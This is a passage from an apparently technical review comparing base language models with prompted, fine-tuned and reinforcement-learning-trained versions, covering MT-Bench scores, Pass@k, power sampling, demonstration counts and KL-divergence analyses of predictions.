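| Llama-2-70B | 3.60 | 4.10 | 4.15 | 3.75 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.60 | 5.05 | 4.15 | 5.95 |
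| Llama-3-70B | 3.80 | 7.35 | 4.35 | 7.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.25 | 6.50 | 4.35 | 6.40 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 3.40 | 3.95 | 4.60 | 4.35 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 3.35 | 3.40 | 3.80 | 5.45 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 5.85 | 7.03 | 5.25 | 7.10 |
| GPT-4 | 5.98 | 6.80 | 5.55 | 8.55 |

For Llama-3-70B, the tuned assistant leads the prompted base model by 3.55 points in mathematics and 3.50 in coding, compared with 2.34 overall. It also leads by 3.55 in extraction (pulling facts out of a given text), so the base model's weakness extends to tasks that need no calculation.

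Other pairs don't fit the pattern. GPT-4-Base trails GPT-4 by 4.02 points in the humanities but by only 0.82 in mathematics, where the gap between the two is smallest. Averaged over all nine pairs, the assistants' lead is largest in writing, at 1.77 points, followed by coding (1.61), extraction (1.56), reasoning (1.53) and mathematics (1.46). The other three categories have gaps of about 1.2.

The category scores are also imprecise. With ten questions and two turns, each score averages 20 answers, so changing one answer's score from 1 to 10 moves the average by 0.45. Two answers could therefore account for the gap of 0.82 for GPT-4, but not for a gap of 3.5 points. Zhao and colleagues don't separate the turns within a category, so a low score in mathematics may partly reflect the prompted base models' trouble with follow-ups. GPT-4, the judge, is also least reliable when grading mathematics.

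The repetition penalty of 1.15, which only the base models received, also handicaps them. In the usual implementation, it divides the positive score of any token that has already appeared. A token with a score of 20 drops to 17.4, which makes it about 13 times less likely relative to the others. A model can often use a synonym in prose, but it has to repeat numbers in a calculation and variable names in a program. Nobody seems to have measured how much the penalty hurts base models in these two categories.

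### Training on more worked examples

Tests with definite answers give a clearer picture. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on increasingly large sets of examples. The sizes were 0, 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000, up to the amount of data available for each task:

| Task | Training examples | Test |
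|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7,500 from GSM8K | GSM8K's 1,319 test problems |
| Coding | 10,000 from StarCoder Self-Align | HumanEval+ |
| Questions that need several facts | 2,700 from SubQA | 100 held-out questions |
| Instruction following | 5,000 from Conifer or 15,000 from Dolly | IFEval |

GSM8K is a collection of school-level word problems, and URIAL's sum about Natalia's clips comes from it. In every task, accuracy $P$ roughly followed a power law in the number of examples $D$:

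$$P = a D^{1/b}$$

For Llama-3-8B in mathematics, $a = 19.47$ and $b = 7.66$. The curve gives about 36% after 100 examples, 48% after 1,000 and 62% after 7,500, so each tenfold increase in examples multiplies the score by 1.35. In coding, $b$ is 23.43, and the same increase multiplies the score by only 1.10. Coding may have gained less because its training examples came from a different source than its test, while the mathematics examples and test came from the same collection. The formula can't describe the untrained model, for which it predicts a score of zero.

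To find out what was improving, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o label formatting, reasoning and arithmetic errors in wrong answers from Llama 3 models before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on 100 examples, 1,000 examples or the full set. An answer could have more than one type of error. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling. They conclude that a few examples teach the style of a solution and that more examples improve the reasoning.

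A separate comparison shows how easily a judge can miss this difference. Researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on either LIMA's 1,000 general examples or 1,000 from GSM8K. The GSM8K model solved 46.5% of the test problems and the LIMA model 14.7%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers, it chose the LIMA model's in 84.4% of cases and the GSM8K model's in 0.24%. The LIMA model's answers were chatty but mostly wrong, so gaps on MT-Bench may not be a good guide to gaps in accuracy.

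The study doesn't show how much a prompt could have improved the starting scores, because the models received no demonstrations at test time, even when they had no fine-tuning. Fewer reasoning errors also don't necessarily mean that a model gained a new ability. A model that finds the right method in one attempt out of five will make many reasoning errors, and training could remove most of them by making that method its usual choice.

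### One attempt and twenty attempts

Pass@k helps separate a missing ability from an unreliable one. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

The benchmark score is the average over all problems. Suppose a test has ten problems. A base model solves each of them 20% of the time, while a tuned model solves six of them 90% of the time and never solves the other four:

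| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 20% | 0.6 × 90% = 54% |
| Pass@20 | 1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 99% | 60% |

The tuned model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer. The base model can solve more of the problems over many attempts, but a user who can't check its answers won't know which ones to trust.

Guessing can also raise Pass@k. On a multiple-choice question with four options, 20 random guesses include the right one 99.7% of the time. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, but 256 random guesses would still include the right one about 23% of the time. A high Pass@k is more convincing when the answer is hard to guess or the attempts contain valid reasoning.

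### Base models given twenty attempts

Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, used Pass@20 to test 16 models, made up of eight base models and their tuned versions. The sizes ranged from 0.6 billion parameters to the trillion of Kimi-K2. On GSM8K, with and without eight worked examples in the prompt, the results included:

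| Model | Base, no examples | Tuned, no examples | Base, eight examples | Tuned, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-3B | 56.7 | 61.9 | 73.9 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.7 | 67.0 | 96.2 | 97.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | 90.8 | 58.2 | 95.4 | 91.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.6 | 69.9 | 97.1 | 95.8 |
| Kimi-K2 | 98.9 | 67.6 | 97.9 | 95.8 |

Without examples, most of the larger base models beat their tuned versions by about 30 points. Munjal and colleagues take this as a sign that tuned models depend on particular prompts and that large base models already have much of the necessary reasoning.

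The two groups were sampled differently, however. For the base models, the researchers used a method that starts 20 answers from 20 different first tokens and then always picks the most probable next token, which guarantees some variety. For the tuned models, they drew 20 ordinary samples at a temperature of 0.05. At that setting, a token half as probable as the favourite becomes about a million times less likely to be chosen than the favourite. The 20 answers are therefore nearly identical, and the tuned models' Pass@20 is not much higher than their Pass@1.

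The base models also had help with formatting. A small language model read each of their answers and extracted the result, while the tuned models had to put their reasoning and result into JSON themselves. A formatting problem would explain why Kimi-K2 appears to fail a third of these school problems when given no examples but very few when given some. Munjal and colleagues leave a comparison with identical sampling to future work.

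Even the choice of grading program changes the outcome. On Math-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the base version of Qwen3-14B led its tuned version by 10.8 points with the standard grader but by 0.8 with another grader, Math-Verify. The base version of Qwen3-8B led by 12.4 points with the standard grader and had no lead with Math-Verify. Small models were an exception, since the tuned Llama-3-3B led by over 30 points with both graders. Neither grader is fully reliable. In one example that the researchers checked by hand, Math-Verify rejected a correct fraction because it was written with a different typesetting command.

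The team's results on medical calculations appear to contain copying errors. The base versions of SmolLM-3B and Llama-3-3B have identical scores in six of seven categories, and one row for the base Qwen3-0.6B repeats, digit for digit, a row for Qwen3-8B under a different prompt. The reported advantage of base models on that benchmark therefore needs checking. The GSM8K results still show that large base models can find the right answer to nearly every problem within 20 attempts, but they don't show that tuned models would solve fewer problems under equal conditions.

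### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

If good solutions are already among a base model's possible outputs, a better sampling method might find them without a checker or any training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this with a method called power sampling. A base model assigns a probability $p(x)$ to every complete text $x$. Power sampling aims for the distribution

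$$\pi_\alpha(x) = \frac{p(x)^\alpha}{\sum_{x'} p(x')^\alpha}$$

with $\alpha$ greater than 1. This sharpens the distribution, since probable texts gain and improbable ones lose. With $\alpha = 4$, a text that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

Lowering the temperature also favours probable text, but it does so one token at a time. Suppose an answer can begin with A or B. A has a single continuation, with a total probability of 0.4, and B has three, with 0.2 each. The model normally begins with B 60% of the time. At $\alpha = 2$, the two methods weight the first token differently:

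| | Weight of A | Weight of B | Choice of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | 0.4² = 0.16 | 0.6² = 0.36 | 69% |
| Power distribution | 0.4² = 0.16 | 3 × 0.2² = 0.12 | 43% |

Sampling at low temperature makes B more likely because its continuations have a higher total probability. The power distribution gives more weight to A because A leads to the most probable complete answer. Karan and Du argue that this helps with reasoning, where a plausible first step can leave a model with only poor ways to continue.

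Nobody can compute the sum over all possible texts, so the researchers approximate the distribution with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard method that needs only ratios of probabilities:

1. The base model extends the answer by a block of 192 tokens, at a temperature of 0.25.
2. The program picks a random position anywhere in the answer so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block.
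3. The program replaces the old version $x$ with the new version $x'$ with probability

$$A = \min\left\{1, \frac{p(x')^\alpha \, q(x \mid x')}{p(x)^\alpha \, q(x' \mid x)}\right\}$$

4. After ten such proposals, the program keeps the current version and moves on to the next block.

Here $q(x' \mid x)$ is the probability of proposing $x'$ when the current version is $x$. Including it corrects for the rewriting step's bias toward some texts. The procedure doesn't check whether an answer is correct. For a typical answer of 679 tokens, it generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

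Karan and Du compared power sampling with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a problem and makes the better ones more likely. They ran GRPO on competition mathematics only. The tests were MATH500 (the same set as Math-500), HumanEval (164 programming problems with automatic tests) and the Diamond set of GPQA (198 graduate-level science questions with multiple-choice answers). The percentages correct on a single attempt were:

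| Model | Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| | Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| | Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| | GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary sampling | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| | Low temperature | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 |
| | Power sampling | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 |
| | GRPO | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 |
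| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | Ordinary sampling | 40.0 | 21.3 | 27.3 |
| | Low temperature | 47.8 | 58.5 | 29.3 |
| | Power sampling | 50.8 | 73.2 | 36.4 |
| | GRPO | 40.6 | 13.4 | 35.9 |

On MATH500, power sampling achieves 87% of GRPO's gain for the first Qwen model and 86% for the second. Low temperature alone achieves 67% and 54%. Much of the gain that seems to require training therefore comes from avoiding improbable tokens, which fits the earlier finding that base models are sensitive to decoding settings.

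The coding results are less impressive than they look. Power sampling beats GRPO on HumanEval with all three models, but the GRPO models were trained on mathematics, so this isn't a comparison with reinforcement learning for code. The largest margin, 59.8 points, is for Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, which GRPO made worse at coding. That model is already a tuned assistant, so its result can't show what base models can do. The two Qwen models have identical starting scores on HumanEval and GPQA, which could be a coincidence or an error in the table.

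HumanEval also suits base models, because it supplies the beginning of a function for the model to complete. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (2026) compares base and tuned coding models from the Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder families. It reports that most tuned versions were worse at filling in a missing stretch of code, but generally did better when comments in the code explained what to write. Either kind of model can therefore do better at coding, depending on whether the task resembles completing a file or following a request.

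### Later tests of power sampling

Two studies from October 2026 narrow the claim for power sampling. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied power sampling with Karan and Du's settings to three base models and compared these with versions they had trained by reinforcement learning. On MATH-500, power sampling scored 2.4 to 3.5 points higher than ordinary sampling, which was 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning. The ordinary samples were already drawn at a fairly low temperature, 0.6, so this comparison leaves out much of the easy improvement in Karan and Du's results.

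On AIME, which is harder, power sampling gave no consistent gain. Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 9.6% to 13.8% on the 2025 problems, but taking the most probable token at each step gave 13.3%. Qwen3-8B-Base did worse with power sampling than with either alternative. The method seems to work less well on long answers. The share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share ending in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%.

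Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, question the explanation for the gains that do appear. They found that the sampling methods don't get close to the power distribution with a realistic amount of compute. The methods mostly keep whichever text the base model assigns the highest probability. A simple alternative largely reproduced the gains of one of these methods. It generates several answers in parallel and regularly replaces the less probable ones with copies of the most probable.

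Talwar and colleagues then fine-tuned models to match the power distribution more closely. This improved accuracy over low-temperature sampling only when the model was already fairly well suited to the task, so the particular distribution may matter little. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) presents a version that avoids the repeated rewriting and runs over ten times faster, and it interprets the results more optimistically, as support for hidden reasoning ability in base models. In both accounts, a base model's own probabilities help identify better answers, but the AIME results suggest that on hard problems the gains stop well short of those from training.

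### A small share of the tokens

Zhang and colleagues also looked for the changes that produce the rest of the gain. They let Qwen3-4B-Base write the solutions, but at each step they compared its favourite next token with that of the version trained by reinforcement learning. Where the two differed, they inserted the trained model's token. On 120 AIME problems, the results were:

| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
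|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2 | 35.0 |
| Base model with the trained model's token at each disagreement | 18.4 | 43.3 |
| Trained model | 19.3 | 40.0 |

Only about 4% of the tokens came from the trained model, but they recovered 90.5% of the trained model's gain. The base model wrote the rest, though each inserted token also influenced what it wrote next. The solutions nearly doubled in length, from 3,248 tokens to 6,217.

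Beginning with "Alright", as the trained model usually does, recovered 35% of the gain by itself. That figure is rough, because beginning with "Alright, I" recovered only about 17%, and the base model's score varied by about two points between runs. Still, a prompt can easily supply an opening word, so prompting alone may remove some of the difference between a base model and a trained one in mathematics.

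The later tokens are harder to imitate. The trained model often writes "Wait" before checking its work, but when Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to write it at fixed kinds of places, pass@1 fell to 4.5%. Most of the useful replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and the benefit depended on making the right change at the right moment. A fixed rule can't do this, and a few demonstrations probably can't either, though the study didn't test demonstrations.

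### Problems that only the trained model solves

With enough attempts, the base models in the same study caught up with their trained versions. In a larger run on the same 120 problems, the scores were:

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@64 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 10.3 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 19.8 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 61.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 19.8 | 38.6 | 50.2 | 68.3 |
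| Qwen3-8B, trained | 28.3 | 50.1 | 57.4 | 66.8 |

This is a milder version of the reversal in the worked example. Training nearly doubled the smaller model's success rate on one attempt but didn't increase the number of problems it could solve in 256 attempts. Some of the base models' successes in 256 attempts may be lucky guesses. The base model gave an average of 9.4 different final answers in 16 attempts, compared with 8.0 for the trained model, so the base model had somewhat more chances to guess correctly.

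*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) starts with 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved 23.5% of them on an average single attempt and all 29 within 64 attempts. Even so, the paper concludes that longer training can modestly improve reasoning.

A token limit can make the difference between base and tuned models look larger than it is. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 models trained by reinforcement learning with the models they started from, and divided each gain into finishing, reliability and reach. Finishing means producing an answer before the token limit, and reliability means being right once finished. If the original model finishes 60% of its attempts and gets 70% of those right, while the trained model finishes 90% and gets 80% of those right, the score rises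 from 42% to 72%. Finishing accounts for 24 of those 30 points ($0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.24$) and reliability for the other 6 ($0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.06$).

Reach counts the problems that the trained model solved but the original model finished eight times and got wrong every time, minus the problems for which the reverse was true. It added at most 2.1 points on any of the four mathematics and physics test sets. With short limits of about 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, finishing accounted for 82% of the change. Yang examined 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and the advantage remained in 3.5% of them after further sampling or reading. The original models had already learned to reason at length through earlier post-training, so the results are better evidence about the last stage of training than about the whole path from a base model.

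Other experiments do find that reinforcement learning widens the range of solvable problems. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that applying it directly to a model taken from the middle of pretraining raised both Pass@1 and Pass@32 on GSM8K, while applying it after fine-tuning only sharpened what the model already did. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved on MATH500 from 49.8% to 60.4% at Pass@1 and from 95.4% to 96.2% at Pass@256. The Pass@256 gain amounts to four problems out of 500, and the starting model was already a tuned assistant.

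These results make it unsafe to conclude that training never adds an ability. The effect probably depends on the starting model, the problems chosen and the length of training. The experiments used fairly small models.

### Learning the form before the method

Fine-tuning may matter mainly because it prepares a model for reinforcement learning. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, tested this on OLMo-2-1B, a base model with a billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on different examples and then gave every version the same reinforcement learning on GSM8K. Their main measure was Pass@2:

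| Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning | Pass@2 afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 35.0% |
| Correct GSM8K solutions | 60.7% |
| Eight short sums with correct answers | 60.9% |
| Eight short sums with wrong answers | 69.3% |

One of the wrong examples gives 26 as the sum of 655 and 115. Such an example can't teach arithmetic, but it shows where to put the reasoning and the final answer. Misra and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning taught the model the form of a solution, and that the model then found a working method through reinforcement learning. The errors themselves probably weren't what helped, since correct sums did slightly better in some of the larger sets.

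In this case, eight examples that were useless as mathematics almost doubled the final score. This helps interpret the results of Raghavendra and colleagues, whose models kept improving with thousands of correct solutions because fine-tuning was their only training. When reinforcement learning followed, a model's accuracy right after fine-tuning had almost no correlation with its final accuracy. The eight-example experiment covers one small model and one benchmark, and it leaves open whether the examples would help if they were only in the prompt.

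## The same examples in the prompt and in training

Misra and colleagues trained a model on eight short sums, which would also have fitted in a prompt. Using the same examples in a prompt and in training shows what changing the weights adds. Zhao and colleagues made this comparison with general requests. On opening questions, prompting matched or beat fine-tuning when there were at most a few dozen examples, but fine-tuning was clearly better on follow-ups.

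### Why released assistants are an unfair yardstick

Most of the comparisons so far are between a base model prompted with three demonstrations and an assistant trained on far more data in several stages. If the assistant scores higher, the cause could be the amount of data, the preference training or the change to the weights, and the score doesn't separate these.

The gap between a prompted base model and a tuned assistant can depend a lot on the assistant. Ponce and Etchegoyhen (2025), in *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning*, used URIAL's test set in English and averaged the five quality scores, leaving out safety. EuroLLM-9B scored 4.27 with URIAL and 4.29 as a tuned assistant, while Llama-3.1-8B scored 3.85 and 4.62. Only the Llama assistant had preference training, which the researchers think is a likely reason for its larger lead. The two models also differ in their pretraining,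 so the comparison is only weak evidence for that explanation.

A fine-tuned base model can also outperform a released assistant. In *Instruct-SkillMix*, Kaur, Park and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Mistral-7B-v0.2 on 4,000 examples. The resulting model had a 36.7% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 17.1% for the official assistant. To make the examples, they had GPT-4-Turbo list topics and the skills needed to answer questions about them. For each example, it then wrote a query that required two randomly chosen skills, and a good answer to it. The set cost under $600.

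For their matched comparison, Zhao and colleagues drew random examples from this SkillMix set and either put them in a base model's prompt or fine-tuned the base model on them. A tuned assistant wrote the answers in the set, so both methods draw on that assistant's post-training.

### Up to 250 demonstrations

First-turn MT-Bench scores leveled off at about 20 to 30 demonstrations in tests that used up to 50 for Mistral-7B-v0.2 and up to 250 for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's score declined slightly beyond 100. Keeping URIAL's own three demonstrations in the prompt made no significant difference.

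AlpacaEval 2.0, with ten times as many questions, gives a similar picture:

| Random SkillMix demonstrations | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | 11.6% |
| 10 | 14.9% | 15.1% |
| 20 | 13.2% | 15.2% |
| 30 | 12.5% | 13.9% |
| 50 | 13.8% | 15.5% |

Almost all of the gain comes from the first ten demonstrations. Lin and colleagues had found that URIAL did worse with eight demonstrations than with three, so the quality of the added demonstrations probably matters. Zhao and colleagues got lower scores when they took the demonstrations from Evol-Instruct, an older synthetic dataset.

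The best number of demonstrations also depends on the model. With 12 instead of 3, Ponce and Etchegoyhen reduced Llama-3.1-8B's deficit from 0.76 points to 0.48 and put EuroLLM-9B 0.06 ahead of its assistant. The much smaller Llama-3.2-1B did best with 6 and did worse with 24 than with 3. EuroLLM-1.7B broke down at 24, probably because its context holds only 4,096 tokens.

Other tasks can use many more examples. *AdapShot* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B peaked at 78% with 256 examples on QNLI, a test of whether a passage contains the answer to a question. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 76% with 256 examples to 73% with 512. In *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting* (2026), base Llama-3.1-8B sorted bank customers' queries into categories. It performed near chance with one to five examples per category and was still improving between 50 and 70.

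Zhao and colleagues suspect that a chat model learns the style of a response from its demonstrations, and that this signal is too weak for large numbers of demonstrations to help. This seems plausible, because a new example in a classification task may show how to label a borderline case, while the thirtieth chat example mostly repeats the first ten.

### Searching for better demonstrations

Since adding random examples soon stops helping, Zhao and colleagues tried choosing them. Their greedy search adds one demonstration at a time and never revisits an earlier choice:

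1. Draw 100 random examples from SkillMix.
2. Add each one to URIAL as a fourth demonstration, and run MT-Bench on all 100 prompts. GPT-4-Turbo serves as the judge because it is cheaper and faster than GPT-4.
3. Keep the example with the highest first-turn score.
4. Repeat for a fifth and a sixth demonstration, testing only candidates whose earlier scores passed a threshold of 6.2.

The researchers then scored the winning prompts with GPT-4, the usual judge:

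| Prompt | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, AlpacaEval | Llama, MT-Bench | Llama, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URIAL | 7.00 | 8.2% | 6.95 | 7.3% |
| One addition | 7.52 | 7.5% | 7.61 | 8.6% |
| Two additions | 7.47 | 7.8% | 7.77 | 8.2% |
| Three additions | 7.43 | 8.6% | 7.81 | 8.2% |

Llama-3.1-8B gains 0.66 points from the first addition and only 0.20 from the next two, while Mistral gains nothing after the first. One well-chosen example matches the best score that either model reached with dozens of random ones.

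However, the search chose prompts for their performance on MT-Bench's 80 questions, and their gains on AlpacaEval are small. With both models, three random SkillMix examples win more AlpacaEval comparisons than any prompt from the search.

Nor does it have to suit another model. In a separate search, Zhao and colleagues chose Evol-Instruct examples for Mistral-7B-v0.2, then gave the same prompts to two other base models. The first-turn MT-Bench scores were:

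| Prompt | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Llama-2-7B-80k | Mixtral-8x22B |
|---|---|---|---|
| URIAL | 6.99 | 5.19 | 8.28 |
| One addition | 7.46 | 5.56 | 8.36 |
| Two additions | 7.69 | 5.57 | 7.79 |
| Three additions | 7.68 | 5.10 | 8.58 |

The second addition raises Mistral's score but lowers Mixtral's by more than half a point, and the third brings Llama-2-7B-80k, a long-context version of Llama 2, back to slightly below its URIAL score. Because the changes are so irregular, some of the variation is probably noise. Still, the results fit Zhao and colleagues' suspicion that each base model has its own best demonstrations, which they attribute to differences in pretraining.

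### Fine-tuning on 3 to 4,000 examples

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the same two base models on as few as 3 and as many as 4,000 SkillMix examples. They repeated the runs with different random draws, five times for Mistral and three for Llama.

On Mistral, fine-tuning and prompting have almost identical first-turn scores with 3 to 50 examples. Fine-tuning keeps improving with more examples, but the prompt can't hold more than about 50. The later improvement therefore shows that training can use more data, not that each example helps more in training than in a prompt.

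On Llama-3.1-8B, prompting scores higher than fine-tuning when both use the same 3 to 30 examples. Fine-tuning needs at least 2,000 examples to match the best prompted score, which took 20 to 30. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result, with three examples in the prompt matching fine-tuning on 5,000. In that study, too, fine-tuning improved with more examples while prompting got worse.

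Llama's slow start may partly reflect how little the researchers trained it. For sets of up to 300 examples, they made six passes over the data at a low learning rate. With 30 examples in batches of eight, that is about 24 weight updates. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, found that Llama 3 models needed a median of 37 passes to reach their best score on an artificial language, compared with 7.5 for Llama 2 models. Learning an artificial language is a very different task, but longer training might well have narrowed prompting's lead.

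It is surprising that three examples are enough to train on. In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Adaptation* (2025), 16 examples were too few to teach a model to label parts of speech, and 64 or more worked much better. That study used LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, while Huang and colleagues used the similar QLoRA, so the methods differ as well as the tasks. A base model's training data presumably already contains many helpful answers, so three examples may only have to make that kind of text more likely.

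Data quality matters whether the examples are in the prompt or in training. In both cases, Evol-Instruct gives lower scores than SkillMix at every size. With fine-tuning, the difference is smaller on Llama-3.1-8B than on Mistral, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that a better pretrained model may partly compensate for worse data.

Training on enough good data has worked much better than prompting. Kaur and colleagues report a 38.3% win rate on AlpacaEval for Mistral after training on 1,000 SkillMix examples, while the best result with SkillMix in the prompt was 14.9%. The two teams used different set-ups and numbers of examples, but the gap is large. Kaur and colleagues found no further gain at 4,000 examples, so fine-tuning on this data also levels off, but after many more examples and at a higher score than prompting.

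### Follow-ups after single-turn examples

Adding single-turn demonstrations to a prompt lowers second-turn scores, but training on the same kind of examples raises them, in Mistral's case almost to the level of its official assistant. Yet every SkillMix example is a single exchange, so neither the prompt nor the training data contains an example of a follow-up.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning generalises better to tasks unlike its examples. The two methods also differ in what the model reads when a user sends a follow-up message. A fine-tuned model reads only the current conversation, while a prompted model also reads the series of unrelated example exchanges before it, which misleads it. Fine-tuning also trains the model on single exchanges, but never joins them into one document.

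So the prompted model's decline may come more from the arrangement of the examples than from a weaker ability to generalise. The improvement from two-turn demonstrations supports this explanation, as does the harm URIAL did to a tuned assistant's follow-ups. Fine-tuning a model on documents that each contain many unrelated exchanges would test it directly. If the model's second-turn score also fell, the arrangement would be responsible. Zhao and colleagues didn't try this.

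### Where the predictions change

Similar scores can hide different changes inside the model. To look for them, Zhao and colleagues compared next-token predictions using KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{v} p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

Here $v$ runs over every token in the vocabulary, and $p(v)$ and $q(v)$ are the probabilities that two models give it. *Features as Rewards* (2026) applies the same formula to a base model and its trained version. The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical, and it grows when $p$ gives high probability to tokens that have low probability under $q$. Swapping $p$ and $q$ usually changes the value, and Zhao and colleagues don't give the order they used.

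Suppose only two tokens are possible at each position, and $p$ is the adapted model and $q$ the base model. With natural logarithms, the divergence is:

| Position | Adapted model | Base model | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the answer | 80% "Hello", 20% "The" | 10% "Hello", 90% "The" | 1.36 |
| Later in the answer | 80% "solar", 20% "wind" | 75% "solar", 25% "wind" | 0.007 |

At the start, the adapted model would probably begin in a different way. Later, the two models would nearly always write the same thing.

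Zhao and colleagues compared base Mistral-7B-v0.2 with three adapted versions: the base model with URIAL, a version fine-tuned on 3 SkillMix examples, and a version fine-tuned on all 4,000. They took 25 SkillMix queries with their written answers. At each position in an answer, each model predicted the next token from the query and the answer so far.

The earlier observation that URIAL changes only the first few predictions comes from this measurement. After those predictions, the divergence drops to nearly 0. Fine-tuning on just three examples keeps the divergence above 0 throughout the measured part of the answer, with a higher average, and fine-tuning on 4,000 increases it further.

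The prompt's effect is probably brief because the first few tokens of an orderly answer already establish what kind of text the base model is continuing, so the demonstrations add little after that. Training changes the weights, which affect every prediction, including those where the style is already clear. This is compatible with Lin and colleagues' finding that a base model's first choice of token usually matches that of its tuned assistant, because training can shift the probabilities without changing which token is most likely.

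Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Take Off the Training Wheels! Progressive In-Context Learning for Effective Alignment*, found the same pattern for prompts on Llama-2-7B, with 100 examples from another dataset. They then applied this finding by removing the demonstrations after the first ten tokens of the answer. Their method also copies some of the model's internal state from the markers between the query and the answer, so some information from the demonstrations remains. It scored higher than ordinary prompting and ran up to 5.45 times faster. This is stronger evidence than the divergence alone, because the model finished its answers without the demonstrations in its context.

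The evidence about fine-tuning is more limited. It comes from one model and 25 test examples, and the researchers cut the answers short, so it doesn't show the way long answers end or anything about follow-ups. The prompt used URIAL's demonstrations while training used SkillMix examples, so this part of the study isn't a matched comparison. The most heavily trained model had also already seen the 25 test answers, because its 4,000 training examples were the whole of SkillMix.

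Divergence also doesn't show which changes improve the answer. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, trained LoRA adapters and switched them on for only part of the text. Across 18 models and six tasks, an adapter kept 83% of its benefit when active only while the model read the input, and 12% when active only while the model wrote the answer. Much of the shift that Zhao and colleagues measured over the answer could therefore be a side effect. But the study mostly used tasks whose answer is a fixed label, so long chat answers may behave differently.

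Post-training does not always shift a model's predictions steadily throughout a response. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compares the predictions of models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics with those of their base models, using a symmetric measure related to KL divergence. On average, the difference is largest at the start of a response, smaller in the middle and slightly larger again at the end.

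### Matched comparisons since 2024

Later studies on other tasks have found that fine-tuning doesn't always generalise better than prompting. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash invented facts either in its prompt or as training data. In one test, each fact gave a fictional celebrity's name followed by a description, and the model had to pick the right name from a description. With the whole dataset in the prompt, it was almost always right. After fine-tuning, it was almost always wrong, because it tended to pick names that had been the right completion in training.

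Prompting's advantage over fine-tuning was smaller with nonsense words, and fine-tuning did better than chance on reversed facts that belonged to a larger, consistent body of knowledge. Lampinen and colleagues also had the model draw inferences from the facts in its prompt. When they added those inferences to the training data, fine-tuning often did better than prompting.

These results are consistent with the results on follow-ups. Text in the prompt stays available while the model answers. This helps when the model has to reason from a fact, but hurts when the prompt's layout suggests the wrong kind of continuation. The prompted model in this study was already a tuned assistant, so the results don't show that a base model would do as well.

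Ghosh and colleagues tested 18 base models on artificial languages that could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. They generated strings of symbols from a set of grammar rules and gave each model the same strings either in its prompt or in fine-tuning. They checked whether the model assigned higher probability to new valid strings than to strings with one error. To make the comparison fair, they used the best number of training passes for fine-tuning and the best number of repetitions for prompting.

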